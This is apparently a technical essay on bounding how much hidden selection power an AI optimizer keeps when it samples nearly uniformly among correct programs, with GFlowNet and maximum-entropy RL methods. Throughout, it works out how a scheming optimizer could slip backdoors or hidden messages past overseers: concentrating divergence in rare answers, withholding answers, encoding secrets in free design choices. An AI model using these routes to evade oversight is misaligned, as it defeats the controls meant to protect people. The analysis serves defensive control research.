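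Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checked proofs, has a feature that works this way. A programmer can represent the number −3 by the pair (4, 7) or the pair (1, 4), since 4 − 7 and 1 − 4 both equal −3, and declare such pairs equivalent. Lean accepts a definition of addition once the programmer proves that equivalent pairs give equivalent sums. It rejects a function that returns the first number in the pair, because that number is 4 for one pair and 1 for the other. The method also covers some equivalences for which programmers can't define a normal form.

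At the clinic, staff would send bookings and read the replies without seeing the code, so variable names couldn't carry a message to them, but staff also couldn't review or repair the code. The protection also covers only approved queries. PostgreSQL and MongoDB can return identical lists of free slots, but an intruder who tries default passwords isn't limited to those queries.

### A limit on the number of behaviours

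Dalrymple expects most real problems to have many correct solutions that behave differently, so none of these methods can reduce them to one. Overseers could still try to prove an upper limit on the number of distinct behaviours. If there are at most N, each answer can convey at most log₂ N bits. Dalrymple wants to keep the total flow of hidden information to people, insecure computer systems and machines that synthesise biological sequences very low. He suggests that two bits a day may be acceptable.

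Two bits a day allows one daily choice among four behaviours. If a task has 1,024 possible behaviours, the system could return one answer every five days. If the clinic's trillion programs all behaved differently, one program would use up twenty days' allowance. At this rate, smuggling out a 256-bit encryption key would take 128 days, so overseers could prevent this by replacing their keys every month. A whole year's allowance is 730 bits, or about 91 characters of ordinary text.

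The limit works much better against long messages than against a single harmful choice, because two bits are enough to pick both the database and the date package. Staying within the limit would also require a very detailed specification, down to the wording of each error message and the reply to every malformed request. Dalrymple thinks there will often be too many free choices for this, and in those cases would use GFlowNets to randomise the choices and try to bound the KL divergence from the centroid (average distribution) of correct behaviours.

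### Who defines the classes

Sampling uniformly among equivalence classes avoids overweighting designs that have many trivial variants, but the result depends on how the classes are defined. If the overseers split the PostgreSQL design into two classes according to how it stores dates, MongoDB's probability falls from a half to a third. An optimizer that helped define the classes could split a harmful design into 99 classes and keep the safe design as one, which would raise the probability of choosing the harmful design to 99%. The classes, like the requests, must therefore come from people or a trusted program.

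The people who define the classes may also miss a distinction that the optimizer knows about. For example, they might put programs that use two different date packages in the same class because both packages pass every test, while the optimizer knows that one has a security flaw. If the overseers check only that each class comes up equally often, the optimizer can use the flawed package every time that class comes up. They can prevent this by using outside randomness to draw first a class and then a text within it. If both draws are exactly uniform, the optimizer has no influence even over distinctions that nobody else knows about. If a trained network only approximates the draws, a bias can survive inside the classes. Smaller classes expose more of these biases, but they also give trivial differences more weight.

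A checking system may miss a hidden message that an outside receiver can detect if the receiver has a secret key that the checker lacks. This undercuts the argument of one less worried participant in Dalrymple's discussion, who held that the checker can detect any hidden message the receiver can. A checker also needs to know what innocent variation looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that classical detection methods require a known distribution of innocent signals, which nobody can feasibly obtain for the reasoning of language models.

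### Short descriptions and omissions

Dalrymple also expects fine-tuning with a GFlowNet objective to penalise complex descriptions, which would leave less room for hidden messages. Uniform sampling over texts instead favours long programs. Long texts vastly outnumber short ones, so most correct programs under a given size limit are padded almost to the limit. Any preference for short programs therefore has to come from the reward.

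Suppose the reward halves with each extra bit of length. A thousand variants of a program that each add ten bits of comments then have a combined weight 1,000/1,024 that of the original. Adding them roughly doubles the design's weight, whereas under uniform sampling it would multiply that weight by about a thousand. A preference for brevity can therefore reduce the influence of trivial variants without anyone defining classes. But it also favours whichever database takes less code to set up, for reasons unrelated to safety.

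*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a post introducing a paper by Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others on AI with provable safety guarantees. A commenter objected that a system can manipulate people by leaving information out. Suppose a drug trial has twenty findings and a summary has room for five. There are 15,504 possible selections, all about equally short, and a system could choose one that omits every finding against the drug. The commenter guessed that Dalrymple's penalty for biased sampling might be meant to address this, but wasn't convinced it would. Exactly uniform sampling would remove the deliberate slant, but it would also omit any given finding 75% of the time, even a fatal side effect.

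A preference for short programs can make omissions more common, since code that never sets a database password is shorter than code that does. The commenter doubted that reducing any simple quantity always makes a system safer, and expected penalties on such quantities to remove helpful behaviour too.

Dalrymple raised a related idea in the same discussion. Training could compare the outcomes of a system's actions with the outcomes one would expect if one knew only that the goal had been met. This would penalise a system for causing things that the goal doesn't require. The commenter called this "a two-edged sword", because people want many things that their specifications don't mention, such as a password on the clinic's database.

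## How much selection power remains when sampling is only nearly uniform?

A trained network is unlikely to give a trillion programs exactly equal probabilities, so overseers need to know how much selection power a small error leaves the optimizer. Dalrymple proposed limiting that error by bounding the KL divergence from the centroid of correct behaviours. He expected this divergence to limit how much information the optimizer could send by adopting a biased policy, but he offered the idea as a hope and said he hadn't worked out all the details. The bound could be proven, or it could be a statistical estimate that is probably close to the truth.

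The centroid is a Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest average squared distance from a set of points. KL divergence already behaves like a squared distance, so the centroid here is the distribution q with the smallest average divergence from the correct behaviours. Suppose there are n correct answers, y₁ to yₙ, and each correct behaviour is a policy that always returns one of them. The divergence of the i-th policy from q is log₂(1/q(yᵢ)). If all n policies have equal weight, the centroid minimises

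(1/n) · Σ log₂(1/q(yᵢ))

The probabilities q(yᵢ) can't add up to more than 1, and the average divergence is smallest when they are all equal. The centroid is therefore the uniform distribution u, and every single-answer policy is log₂ n bits from it. The order of the two distributions matters because the divergence of q from a single-answer policy is infinite unless q is that policy. With the order reversed, two different answers would have no centroid.

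For a sampler with probabilities p over the correct set, the divergence from the centroid is

KL(p‖u) = Σ p log₂(p·n) = log₂ n − H(p)

where H(p) is the sampler's entropy. If the clinic's correct set holds 2⁴⁰ programs, a sampler with 39.9 bits of entropy is 0.1 bits from uniform.

Some details still need to be worked out. The formula assumes equal weights for all texts. If the overseers instead give the PostgreSQL and MongoDB designs equal weight, sampling from the centroid means choosing a design by coin toss and then a random text of that design. Because u gives wrong answers zero probability, a sampler that returns one even once in a billion draws has infinite divergence from u. Overseers could discard wrong answers and draw again, but the bound would then have to apply to the answers that pass, since an optimizer could fail the check on purpose to force a new draw. The formula also requires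 the size of the correct set, which overseers rarely know, and estimating the divergence from samples is a separate problem.

### From divergence to leaked information

Let m be the optimizer's hidden aim, or anything else it knows and the overseers don't. Let p_m be the distribution of its answers given m, and π(m) an observer's prior probability for m. The observer then expects answers from the mixture p̄ = Σ π(m) p_m. The leaked information is the mutual information I(M;Y) between the hidden aim M and the answer Y, which equals the average KL divergence of p_m from p̄, weighted by π(m).

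Now take any other reference distribution q. Since log(p_m/q) = log(p_m/p̄) + log(p̄/q), averaging over aims and answers gives

Σ π(m) KL(p_m‖q) = I(M;Y) + KL(p̄‖q)

The last term is never negative, so the leakage is at most the average divergence from q, with equality when q is the mixture. If every p_m is within ε bits of uniform, an answer leaks at most ε bits.

The equation also accounts for the fixed habit that Shannon's measure misses. Suppose the optimizer has one of two equally likely aims, half of the correct programs use MongoDB, and all the other choices are random.

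| Behaviour under the two aims | Average divergence from uniform | Leaked information | Standing bias, KL(p̄‖u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always picks MongoDB, the other PostgreSQL | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both always pick MongoDB | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One always picks MongoDB, the other samples uniformly | 0.5 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits |

A limit on the divergence from uniform restricts the message and the bias together, because they add up to it.

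The limit must hold for each p_m separately. When one aim picks MongoDB and the other PostgreSQL, the mixture is exactly uniform, so overseers who pooled the answers of many such systems would find nothing wrong. Similarly, an optimizer that has seen a random forty-bit password could use its bits to make the clinic's forty free choices. Over many passwords, every program would appear equally often, even though each one would encode a whole password. Dalrymple's version avoids this problem if the policy's only randomness is a stream of certified random bits, because the distribution is then taken over those bits with the system's information held fixed.

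An observer's prior beliefs π are also unknown, so a safe bound has to hold for all of them. The largest leakage over all possible π is the channel capacity, and a theorem from data compression relates it to KL divergence. A compression scheme gives short codes to likely messages. If an engineer designs the scheme for a distribution q but the messages follow p, it uses KL(p‖q) more bits per message, on average, than the best scheme would. Engineers call this excess the redundancy. If they know only that p belongs to some family, they can choose q to make the worst redundancy as small as possible. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) credits Gallager with showing that the result equals the capacity of a channel whose input is the member of the family and whose output is the message:

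min_q max_m KL(p_m‖q) = max_π I(M;Y)

For an AI system, the family consists of every policy that training might have produced, with every secret the system might hold. If all of them are within ε bits of uniform, the capacity is at most ε. A broader range of possible policies tends to make it harder to keep them all that close to uniform. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) makes the same point about statistical models, that richer ones tend to have a larger minimax redundancy.

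Conversely, a small capacity guarantees only that some reference is close to all the policies, and that reference could always pick MongoDB. The leakage bound works with any reference, so it also applies to methods that keep an optimizer close to trusted models or to people. A uniform reference adds protection against a bias that all the policies share.

Merhav and Feder proved a stronger version of the theorem, in which nearly every member of the family, not just the worst one, has a redundancy close to the capacity or above it. Here "nearly every" is weighted by the beliefs π that achieve the capacity. If the capacity is large, overseers therefore can't choose a reference that is close to most of the policies under that weighting.

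### From divergence to harm

A leakage bound doesn't directly give the probability of a backdoor. For that, overseers can use the data-processing inequality, one of the properties that van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect and prove. Processing the outcomes of two distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. Sorting all the correct answers into "harmful" and "harmless" is one such process. Let δ be the dangerous share, r the sampler's actual probability of returning a harmful answer, and ε the limit on its divergence from uniform, in bits. Then

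r·log₂(r/δ) + (1 − r)·log₂((1 − r)/(1 − δ)) ≤ ε

The largest r that satisfies this is the worst risk the optimizer can create. The optimizer can always reach that risk by returning a random harmful answer with probability r and a random harmless one otherwise.

| Dangerous share | Worst risk at 0.01 bits | Worst risk at 0.1 bits | Worst risk at 1 bit | Worst risk if no answer has more than twice its uniform probability |
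|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in 1,000,000) | 0.11% | 0.86% | 6.8% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 28% | 2% |
| 1 in 2 | 56% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

One bit of divergence can thus make a one-in-a-million backdoor about 71,000 times as likely, because KL divergence is an average over the sampler's own answers. The optimizer can sample uniformly most of the time and concentrate all the allowed divergence in a few answers. With one bit, it could return a program of its choice out of 2⁴⁰ about 3% of the time. That program could carry a full 40-bit message to an accomplice who had agreed on a code in advance.

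Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, prove a simpler version of the harm bound. The left side of the inequality is at least r·log₂(1/δ) − 1, which gives

r ≤ (ε + 1) / log₂(1/δ)

For the one-in-a-million backdoor and one bit of divergence, this bound gives a risk of 10%, not far above the exact 6.8%. It is much too loose for small divergences, because it still gives 5% at zero bits.

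They studied machine learning, where an algorithm that retains little information about its training examples should also do well on new ones. They found that, for some learning problem, an algorithm can retain only a constant number of bits from m examples and still, with probability at least 1/m, produce a rule that is wrong at least half the time. So in learning, as in sampling, a small average amount of information does not rule out rare, severe failures.

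If a secret reward G can take any value from 0 to 1, a sampler whose divergence from uniform is at most ε bits can raise G's expected value by at most √(ε·ln 2 / 2) over uniform sampling. At 0.01 bits the gain is at most 0.059. This limit follows from a form of Pinsker's inequality given by van Erven and Harremoës, which bounds the difference between two distributions in terms of the square root of their divergence. Because of the square root, cutting the divergence by a factor of 100 cuts the limit only by a factor of 10.

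The divergence must therefore be very small whether harm is rare or common. Keeping the probability of a one-in-a-million backdoor below one in 10,000 requires limiting the divergence to about 0.0005 bits, and keeping that of a flaw found in half of the correct programs below 51% requires a limit of about 0.0003 bits.

### Limiting the largest ratio

The last column of the table instead limits the ratio p(y)/u(y) for every answer y. If this ratio never exceeds K, adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers gives a risk of at most K·δ, so K = 2 can at most double any risk.

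The same holds for expected losses. If one correct program in a million leaks patient records, and each such program loses 10,000 points, uniform sampling loses an average of 0.01 points per program, and a sampler with a maximum ratio of two loses at most 0.02. A sampler one bit from uniform in KL divergence could lose about 680.

Both limits apply to the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter called the order. At order 1 it is the KL divergence, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence never falls as the order rises. A maximum ratio of two therefore implies a KL divergence of at most one bit, but a KL divergence of one bit allows a ratio of 71,000 or more. Limiting the divergence at order 2 is a compromise. A limit of one bit then keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million backdoor to about one in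 a thousand.

When a sampler draws uniformly from a subset A of the correct answers, its Rényi divergence from uniform is log(1/u(A)) at every order, where u(A) is the subset's share of the correct answers. If half of the correct programs use MongoDB, a sampler that draws uniformly from that half has a divergence of one bit, and the largest ratio of its probabilities to the uniform ones is two. Limiting this ratio to two is a strong guarantee against rare backdoors, but no guarantee against a flaw that half of the correct programs have. To keep that flaw's probability at or below 51%, overseers would need a maximum ratio of 1.02.

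Ratio limits are also too sensitive to rare programs. If a network gives one program out of 2⁴⁰ a thousand times its proper probability, it breaks any reasonable limit, although that program would still come up only about once in a billion draws. Differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset, has an approximate form that tolerates such cases. The strict form limits the factor by which changing one record can alter the probability of any result, and the approximate form lets the probability exceed that limit by a small amount β. For a sampler, the corresponding bound on harm is K·δ + β. If K is 2 and β is one in a million, a backdoor with a one-in-a-million chance under uniform sampling has a chance of at most about three in a million.

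Strict ratio limits can require many more examples than limits on average information. Bassily and colleagues show this with a simple learning task in which the rule to learn singles out one item from a large collection. Any learner that satisfies strict differential privacy and outputs a rule of this kind needs more examples as the collection grows. A learner that picks at random among all the rules that fit its examples reveals at most two bits about those examples, and it needs no more examples than the best possible learner.

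That second learner works like a uniform sampler, and the two bits are information about its examples. The clinic's tests correspond to those examples, so even a perfectly uniform draw from the programs that pass can reveal something about the tests. If the clinic tests its service on real patient records, it should assume the resulting program may contain traces of them.

### Adding up over many answers

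Leakage accumulates across answers. If the answers are drawn independently, their divergences of every order add up. If later answers depend on earlier ones, KL divergences still add up, provided we measure each one given the earlier answers and then average over those answers. Leakage also accumulates across the tokens (words or pieces of words) within a long answer. A network that is 0.001 bits from uniform at each token is five bits from uniform after 5,000 tokens, which is enough to guarantee a feature that only one correct program in 32 has.

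In the discussion about hidden messages, a reply to Dalrymple suggested that limiting leakage to something like one bit per sentence would be feasible. A text of 1,000 sentences could then leak 1,000 bits, which is 500 days of Dalrymple's suggested allowance of two bits a day. Such a limit would rule out smuggling a gigabyte, which would take eight billion sentences, but it would not prevent the theft of much smaller secrets, such as a 256-bit encryption key.

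According to the reply, computing time should grow as the leakage ε approaches zero, because such methods usually involve a factor like log(1/ε). This was a guess from experience with similar problems, without a derivation. If the guess is right, the outlook is better than the reply suggests. Reducing the leakage from half a bit per sentence to a thousandth of a bit would multiply the computing time by about ten, and 1,000 sentences would then leak one bit. If the time instead grew in proportion to 1/ε, the same reduction would multiply it by 500.

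Harm that requires several answers depends on how the overseers set the limit. Suppose again that an intruder can get into a ten-component system only if every component has a feature found in half of the correct programs.

| Limit on the sampler | Worst chance that all ten share the feature |
|---|---|
| Exactly uniform | 0.1% |
| Largest ratio of 1.07 for each answer | 0.2% |
| 0.1 bits of KL divergence for each answer, whatever came before | 2.2% |
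| 1 bit of KL divergence for all ten together | 16% |
| Largest ratio of 2 for each answer | 100% |

A limit of one bit across all ten answers allows more harm than a limit of 0.1 bits for each answer, although both add up to one bit. Under the total limit, the optimizer can occasionally use the feature in all ten components and otherwise sample almost honestly. A per-answer limit prevents this if it holds whatever the earlier answers were. Limits on probability ratios multiply across answers, so a factor of two for each answer becomes a factor of 1,024 over ten answers, which permits complete control.

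When a single bad answer is enough, the difference between the two kinds of limit is even larger. Over 1,000 answers, a uniform sampler has about a 0.1% chance of returning at least one program with a one-in-a-million backdoor. With a maximum ratio of two for each answer, the chance is at most 0.2%. A KL limit of 0.01 bits for each answer allows a chance of up to 68%, even though it sounds stricter.

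Repeated answers can't reveal more bits about a secret than it contains, so they can leak at most 256 bits about a 256-bit key. But at 0.01 bits per answer, an optimizer could in principle send the whole key in 25,600 answers, and a company that uses AI agents for most of its programming could request that many in a short time.

### Does one bit matter?

The dispute over Gwern's database example under *How to safely use an optimizer* was about this point. Gwern thought one bit of selection power could be enough to cause disaster when many ordinary plans are unsafe, but agreed that if harmful answers were as rare as Fischer assumed, one bit would be orders of magnitude too little to cause a discernible problem.

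The objection was that controlling the database would take far more influence than an optimizer gets from choosing between two answers that survive Fischer's random constraint. Another participant agreed, and said that measuring optimization in bits is much subtler than it first appears.

Always choosing MongoDB has a KL divergence of only one bit from uniform sampling, however important the database is and however hard it was to work out that it mattered. Choosing the better of two random correct answers diverges less from uniform. If all the correct answers are ranked by how well they serve the hidden aim, and t is an answer's position from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the chosen answer has probability density 2t. No answer therefore becomes more than twice as likely as under uniform sampling, and the KL divergence is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.28 bits.

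The objection therefore holds for Fischer's scheme. With two survivors, MongoDB's probability rises only to 75%, which is too low to produce the unanimity in Gwern's story. If people asked for 24 plans, each with a fresh constraint, about six would use PostgreSQL, and the chance that all 24 used MongoDB would be one in a thousand.

That changes if the optimizer may refuse to answer, because it could withhold its answer whenever both survivors use PostgreSQL. Every plan it delivered would then use MongoDB, and the only sign of interference would be the quarter of requests that went unanswered.

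Gwern's concession about rare harm depends on how the bits are counted. If one bit means that the optimizer chooses between two random survivors, a one-in-a-million backdoor becomes a two-in-a-million backdoor, and Gwern is right that nobody would notice. But if overseers have shown only that a trained sampler is within one bit of uniform in KL divergence, the same backdoor could appear in nearly 7% of programs, so Gwern conceded too much to anyone relying on a bound like Dalrymple's.

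Another commenter worried that even one bit of malicious optimization by a superhuman system could substantially raise the chance of catastrophe, depending on how chaos and quantum randomness work. The concern seems to be that small differences between plans might grow into large differences in the world, and that a sufficiently capable system could foresee where each plan leads. The bounds still apply here because they hold for every set of answers, including one that only the optimizer could identify. If 5% of the correct plans would eventually lead to catastrophe, a choice between two random survivors raises the risk to just under 10%. One bit of KL divergence could raise it to 45%.

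## How do GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning sample in proportion to reward?

GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning can sample from a set of correct answers too large to list, because they build each answer in small steps. Training adjusts the probability of each step until each finished answer's probability is proportional to its reward. If all correct answers earn the same reward and wrong ones earn nothing, both methods sample uniformly from the correct answers.

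### Building an answer step by step

Suppose two designs for the clinic's booking service pass the tests. The modular design needs a calendar module and a database module, which the system can add in either order. The package design is one ready-made component that does both jobs. So three paths lead from an empty project to a finished service: calendar then database, database then calendar, or the package.

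Each stage of construction is a state, and each step is an arrow from one state to the next. Steps only add parts, so no sequence of arrows returns to an earlier state, and the states and arrows form a directed acyclic graph. A state's parents are the states with an arrow into it. The modular design's two parents are the project with only a calendar and the project with only a database.

Bengio and colleagues treated probability as something that flows through this graph, like water through pipes. It enters at the empty project, and R(x) units leave at each finished answer x, where R(x) is the reward for x. At every state in between, the outflow equals the inflow, so the total flow Z is the sum of all the rewards. If F(s) is the flow through a state s and F(s→s′) is the flow along the arrow from s to s′, the flow defines two sets of probabilities:

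P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′) / F(s)

P_B(s|s′) = F(s→s′) / F(s′)

The forward policy P_F gives the probability of each next step, and the backward policy P_B gives the probability that a construction now at s′ came from the parent s.

If both designs earn a reward of 1, then Z = 2. Each design gets one unit of flow, and the modular design's unit can split evenly between its two paths. The flows out of the empty project are then 1/2 to the calendar, 1/2 to the database and 1 to the package. A system that follows P_F takes these steps with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so it produces each design half the time.

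The split between the two orders doesn't have to be even. If 0.9 units took the calendar-first path and 0.1 took the database-first path, the system would start with the calendar 45% of the time and the database 5% of the time, and each design would still come up half the time. *Trajectory balance* (Malkin et al., 2022) notes that each choice of backward policy determines exactly one flow that matches the rewards.

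This leaves the optimizer some freedom. If it learned its own backward policy, it could hide a message in the order of construction, and anyone with access to the edit log could read it. Overseers can prevent this by fixing the backward policy themselves, for example by making all parents of a state equally likely. Fixing the policy may slow training. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) found that a well-trained backward policy speeds up learning in complicated environments.

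### Learning the flow

Nobody knows the flow in advance, so a network has to learn it. GFlowNet researchers mainly use three training conditions, each of which holds when the flow is correct.

| Condition | What must be equal | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Total inflow and total outflow | Every state between the start and the finished answers |
| Detailed balance | F(s)·P_F(s′\|s) and F(s′)·P_B(s\|s′) | Every step |
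| Trajectory balance | Z·∏P_F and R(x)·∏P_B | Every complete path to an answer x |

At a finished answer, the reward R(x) takes the place of the flow. The symbol ∏ means that the probabilities of all the steps on the path are multiplied together. Each condition becomes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides and squaring it. For a path τ that ends at x, the trajectory-balance loss is

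L(τ) = [log (Z·∏P_F / (R(x)·∏P_B))]²

The network learns P_F, an estimate of Z, and sometimes P_B. Logarithms help because the flow near the start can be exponentially larger than the flow near the finished answers, so the early states would dominate a loss based on plain differences.

Flow matching and detailed balance compare neighbouring states. With these methods, a reward at the end of a long path can take many updates to affect the first steps, according to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021). Trajectory balance links the whole path directly to its reward. Unlike flow matching, it does not evaluate the network at every parent of every state, and Whitammer and colleagues found it up to five times faster to run in a molecule-building task.

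The proof that trajectory balance works takes only a few lines. Suppose the loss is zero on every complete path. Then, for every path τ that ends at x,

Z·∏P_F = R(x)·∏P_B

Now add up both sides over all the paths that end at x. On the left, the forward probabilities of these paths add up to P(x), the probability of producing x. On the right, the backward probabilities add up to 1, because anyone who takes x apart step by step must follow exactly one of these paths back to the start. The result is Z·P(x) = R(x), so

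P(x) = R(x) / Z

Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, Z must be the total reward. If each correct answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0, Z is the number of correct answers.

The proof requires zero loss on every path, including paths never tried in training. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small loss guarantees accurate sampling only if the training samples cover the places where the two sides disagree.

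### Rewarding randomness

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't push a model to spread its answers evenly. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* by asking GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The model produced some numbers much more often than others. Rewarding all valid numbers equally taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution highly skewed, because equal rewards don't, on average, push the model from one valid number toward another. Training with a GFlowNet loss reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

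Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning supplies the missing incentive by paying for entropy at each step. Its objective is to maximise the average of

Σ [r(s, s′) + α·H(s)]

over complete paths. Here r(s, s′) is the reward for a step, H(s) is the entropy of the choice made at s, and α sets how much entropy is worth. In this section, logarithms are natural and entropy is in nats unless the text gives bits.

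Consider a single choice among answers with rewards r(y). For any probabilities p, a little algebra gives

Σ p(y)·r(y) + α·H(p) = α·log W − α·KL(p‖p*)

where p*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / W and W is the sum of exp(r(y)/α) over all answers. Only the last term depends on p, and it disappears when p = p*. The best policy is therefore p*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by α. With rewards of 2 and 1 and α = 1, this is the 73% in Eysenbach and Levine's two-action example. The equation also gives the price of selection power. Each bit of divergence from p* costs the system α·ln 2, or about 0.69α points.

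For a sequence of choices, the same calculation starts at the end and works backwards. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, use two quantities. V(s) is the best total of reward and entropy payments still available from s, and Q(s, s′) is the same total if the next step goes to s′. When each step has a certain result, as in writing text, they satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

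Q(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + V(s′)

V(s) = α·log Σ exp(Q(s, s′)/α)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V is zero after the last step. "Soft" refers to V, which is a smoothed maximum of the Q values and approaches the true maximum as α approaches zero. The best policy again has an exponential form:

π(s′|s) = exp((Q(s, s′) − V(s))/α)

A step therefore becomes more likely if it leaves many good continuations open. Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every V except the one at the start, s₀:

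π(τ) = exp((total reward on τ − V(s₀))/α)

If α = 1 and the only reward is log R(x) at the end, the probability of each path to x is proportional to R(x). This is close to what the overseers want, but they want it to hold for answers rather than paths.

The result depends on steps having predictable effects. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference in deterministic environments, but only to approximate inference in others. Adding a line to a file is deterministic, but an agent that sends requests to a live server may get a different reply each time, in which case the exact guarantee no longer applies.

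### Counting paths

In the clinic example, both designs have a reward of 1, so log R(x) = 0 on every path. Plain maximum-entropy learning makes all three paths equally likely. Two of them lead to the modular design, so it is sampled twice as often as the package.

| Path | Plain maximum-entropy learning | GFlowNet with equally likely parents |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, then database | 1/3 | 1/4 |
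| Database, then calendar | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Package | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Modular design in total** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

The bias grows quickly with the number of parts. If the modular design had ten modules that the system could add in any order, 3,628,800 paths would lead to it, and plain maximum-entropy learning would return the package about once in 3.6 million draws. Bengio and colleagues proved that this bias applies generally to samplers that spread their probability over sequences. According to *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), GFlowNets were introduced because of it.

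Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that a change to the reward makes the two methods agree in general. Researchers had previously believed that they agreed only when each answer had a single path. The change adds a reward of log P_B(s|s′) at each step from s to s′. In the clinic example, each path to the modular design then has one step with an added reward of log(1/2), and the package path has none. The path weights become 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which give the GFlowNet's probabilities. In general, each path to x has a weight of R(x)·∏P_B, and these weights add up to R(x) for the same reason as in the trajectory-balance proof.

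*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) extends the correction to any value of α and to tasks that give some reward before the end. Only the total correction along a path matters, so developers can apply it at any step. The paper also proves that the trajectory balance loss is the same as the loss used in an existing method, path consistency learning, up to a factor of α². The two methods performed similarly in the paper's experiments.

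*Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) instead corrects the final reward by subtracting log n(x), where n(x) is the number of paths to x. For the modular design, the correction is log 2. A state's path count is the sum of its parents' counts, so a computer can count paths by working forward from the start. When there are too many states for that, a network can learn log n with soft reinforcement learning on the reversed graph. The matching backward policy, P_B(s|s′) = n(s)/n(s′), makes all paths to a given answer equally likely. It therefore randomises the order of construction as fully as possible, whereas a rule that chooses uniformly among parents can favour some orders over others.

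These corrections must match α, the weight on the entropy bonus. Tiapkin and colleagues' version assumes α = 1. With any other value, developers must multiply the path correction by α, or the bias returns. Suppose the modular design has ten modules and developers use log P_B without multiplying it by α. If α is 0.9, the modular design comes up about 16% of the time instead of 50%, and if α is 1.1, it comes up about 80% of the time. A small mistake in this one setting can therefore greatly shift the choice between designs, even if no optimizer intends it.

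Tiapkin and colleagues think soft reinforcement learning did badly in the original GFlowNet experiments because of a wrong α and missing path corrections. With both corrected, one soft reinforcement learning algorithm matched or beat established GFlowNet losses on several tasks. They also proved that, for any policy, the corrected objective with α = 1 equals log Z minus the KL divergence between the policy's paths and the ideal paths. Since the finished answers can't diverge more than the paths do, the amount by which the objective falls short of log Z is an upper limit on selection power. To use this limit, overseers need to know Z, which for uniform sampling means knowing how many correct answers exist.

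### When wrong answers earn something

The losses take the logarithm of the reward, so they are undefined when the reward is zero. A common solution is to give failures a small positive reward, but if wrong answers vastly outnumber correct ones, the sampler can still produce mostly wrong answers.

Suppose a program is a string of 40 bits, and 2²⁰ (about a million) of the 2⁴⁰ possible strings are correct. Correct strings earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0.001. The total reward is about 1.05 million for the correct strings and about 1.1 billion for the wrong ones. A perfect reward-proportional sampler would therefore return a correct program only about once in 1,050 draws.

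Developers can make the reward steeper by raising it to a power. Correct strings still earn 1, while the reward for wrong strings shrinks.

| Power | Reward for a wrong string | Share of draws that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 99.9% |
| No reward for wrong strings | 0 | 100% |

GFlowNet researchers often raise the reward to a power. Tiapkin and colleagues used powers from 4 to 16 in experiments searching for molecules that bind strongly to a protein. A high power also magnifies differences in reward among correct answers, which makes sampling among them less uniform. If one correct program scores 1 and another scores 0.9, perhaps because it runs slightly slower, the second is 90% as likely as the first at a power of 1, but only about 19% as likely at a power of 16. Overseers should therefore give all passing programs the same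 score before raising the reward to a high power.

Using a hard check to discard wrong strings after sampling also works. All correct strings have the same probability, so the ones that pass are uniformly distributed over the correct set, however many wrong ones are discarded. In the 40-bit example, this takes about 1,050 draws per answer. The system can also avoid some failures during construction if the rules forbid steps that can't lead to a correct answer. This is easy for a misplaced bracket, but the system usually can't tell whether a program will refuse double bookings until the program is finished.

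The same problem arises in maximum-entropy learning if developers set the reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one without taking logarithms. With α = 1, a correct string is only e, or about 2.7, times as likely as a wrong one, so about three draws in a million are correct. To make 99% of draws correct, α must be no more than about 0.054. At that setting, using one bit of selection power lowers the system's score by less than 0.04 points, compared with the 1 point it gets for a correct answer.

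Longer programs make this worse. If only one string in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is correct, α must be below about 0.0014, and using one bit of selection power lowers the objective by only about a thousandth of a point. The ideal policy is still uniform over correct programs, but that small difference is all that training has to remove a standing preference for MongoDB. A hard check avoids this trade-off in principle, because α no longer has to be small to suppress wrong answers. But if correct strings are this rare, a sampler that starts from random text will never find one.

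### Sampling text

A language model adds one token at a time to the end of its text, so only one path leads to any given sequence of tokens. Every state has a single parent, so P_B is always 1 and the path correction disappears. For a token sequence y, the trajectory-balance loss becomes

L(y) = [log (Z·P(y) / R(y))]²

where P(y) is the product of the model's token probabilities. Plain maximum-entropy learning, with log R(y) as the final reward and α = 1, has the same solution.

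A text can often be divided into tokens in several ways, for example when a word can be one token or two shorter ones. Each division is a separate path to the text, so a text with more divisions is sampled more often. Developers can prevent this by accepting only the standard division of each text.

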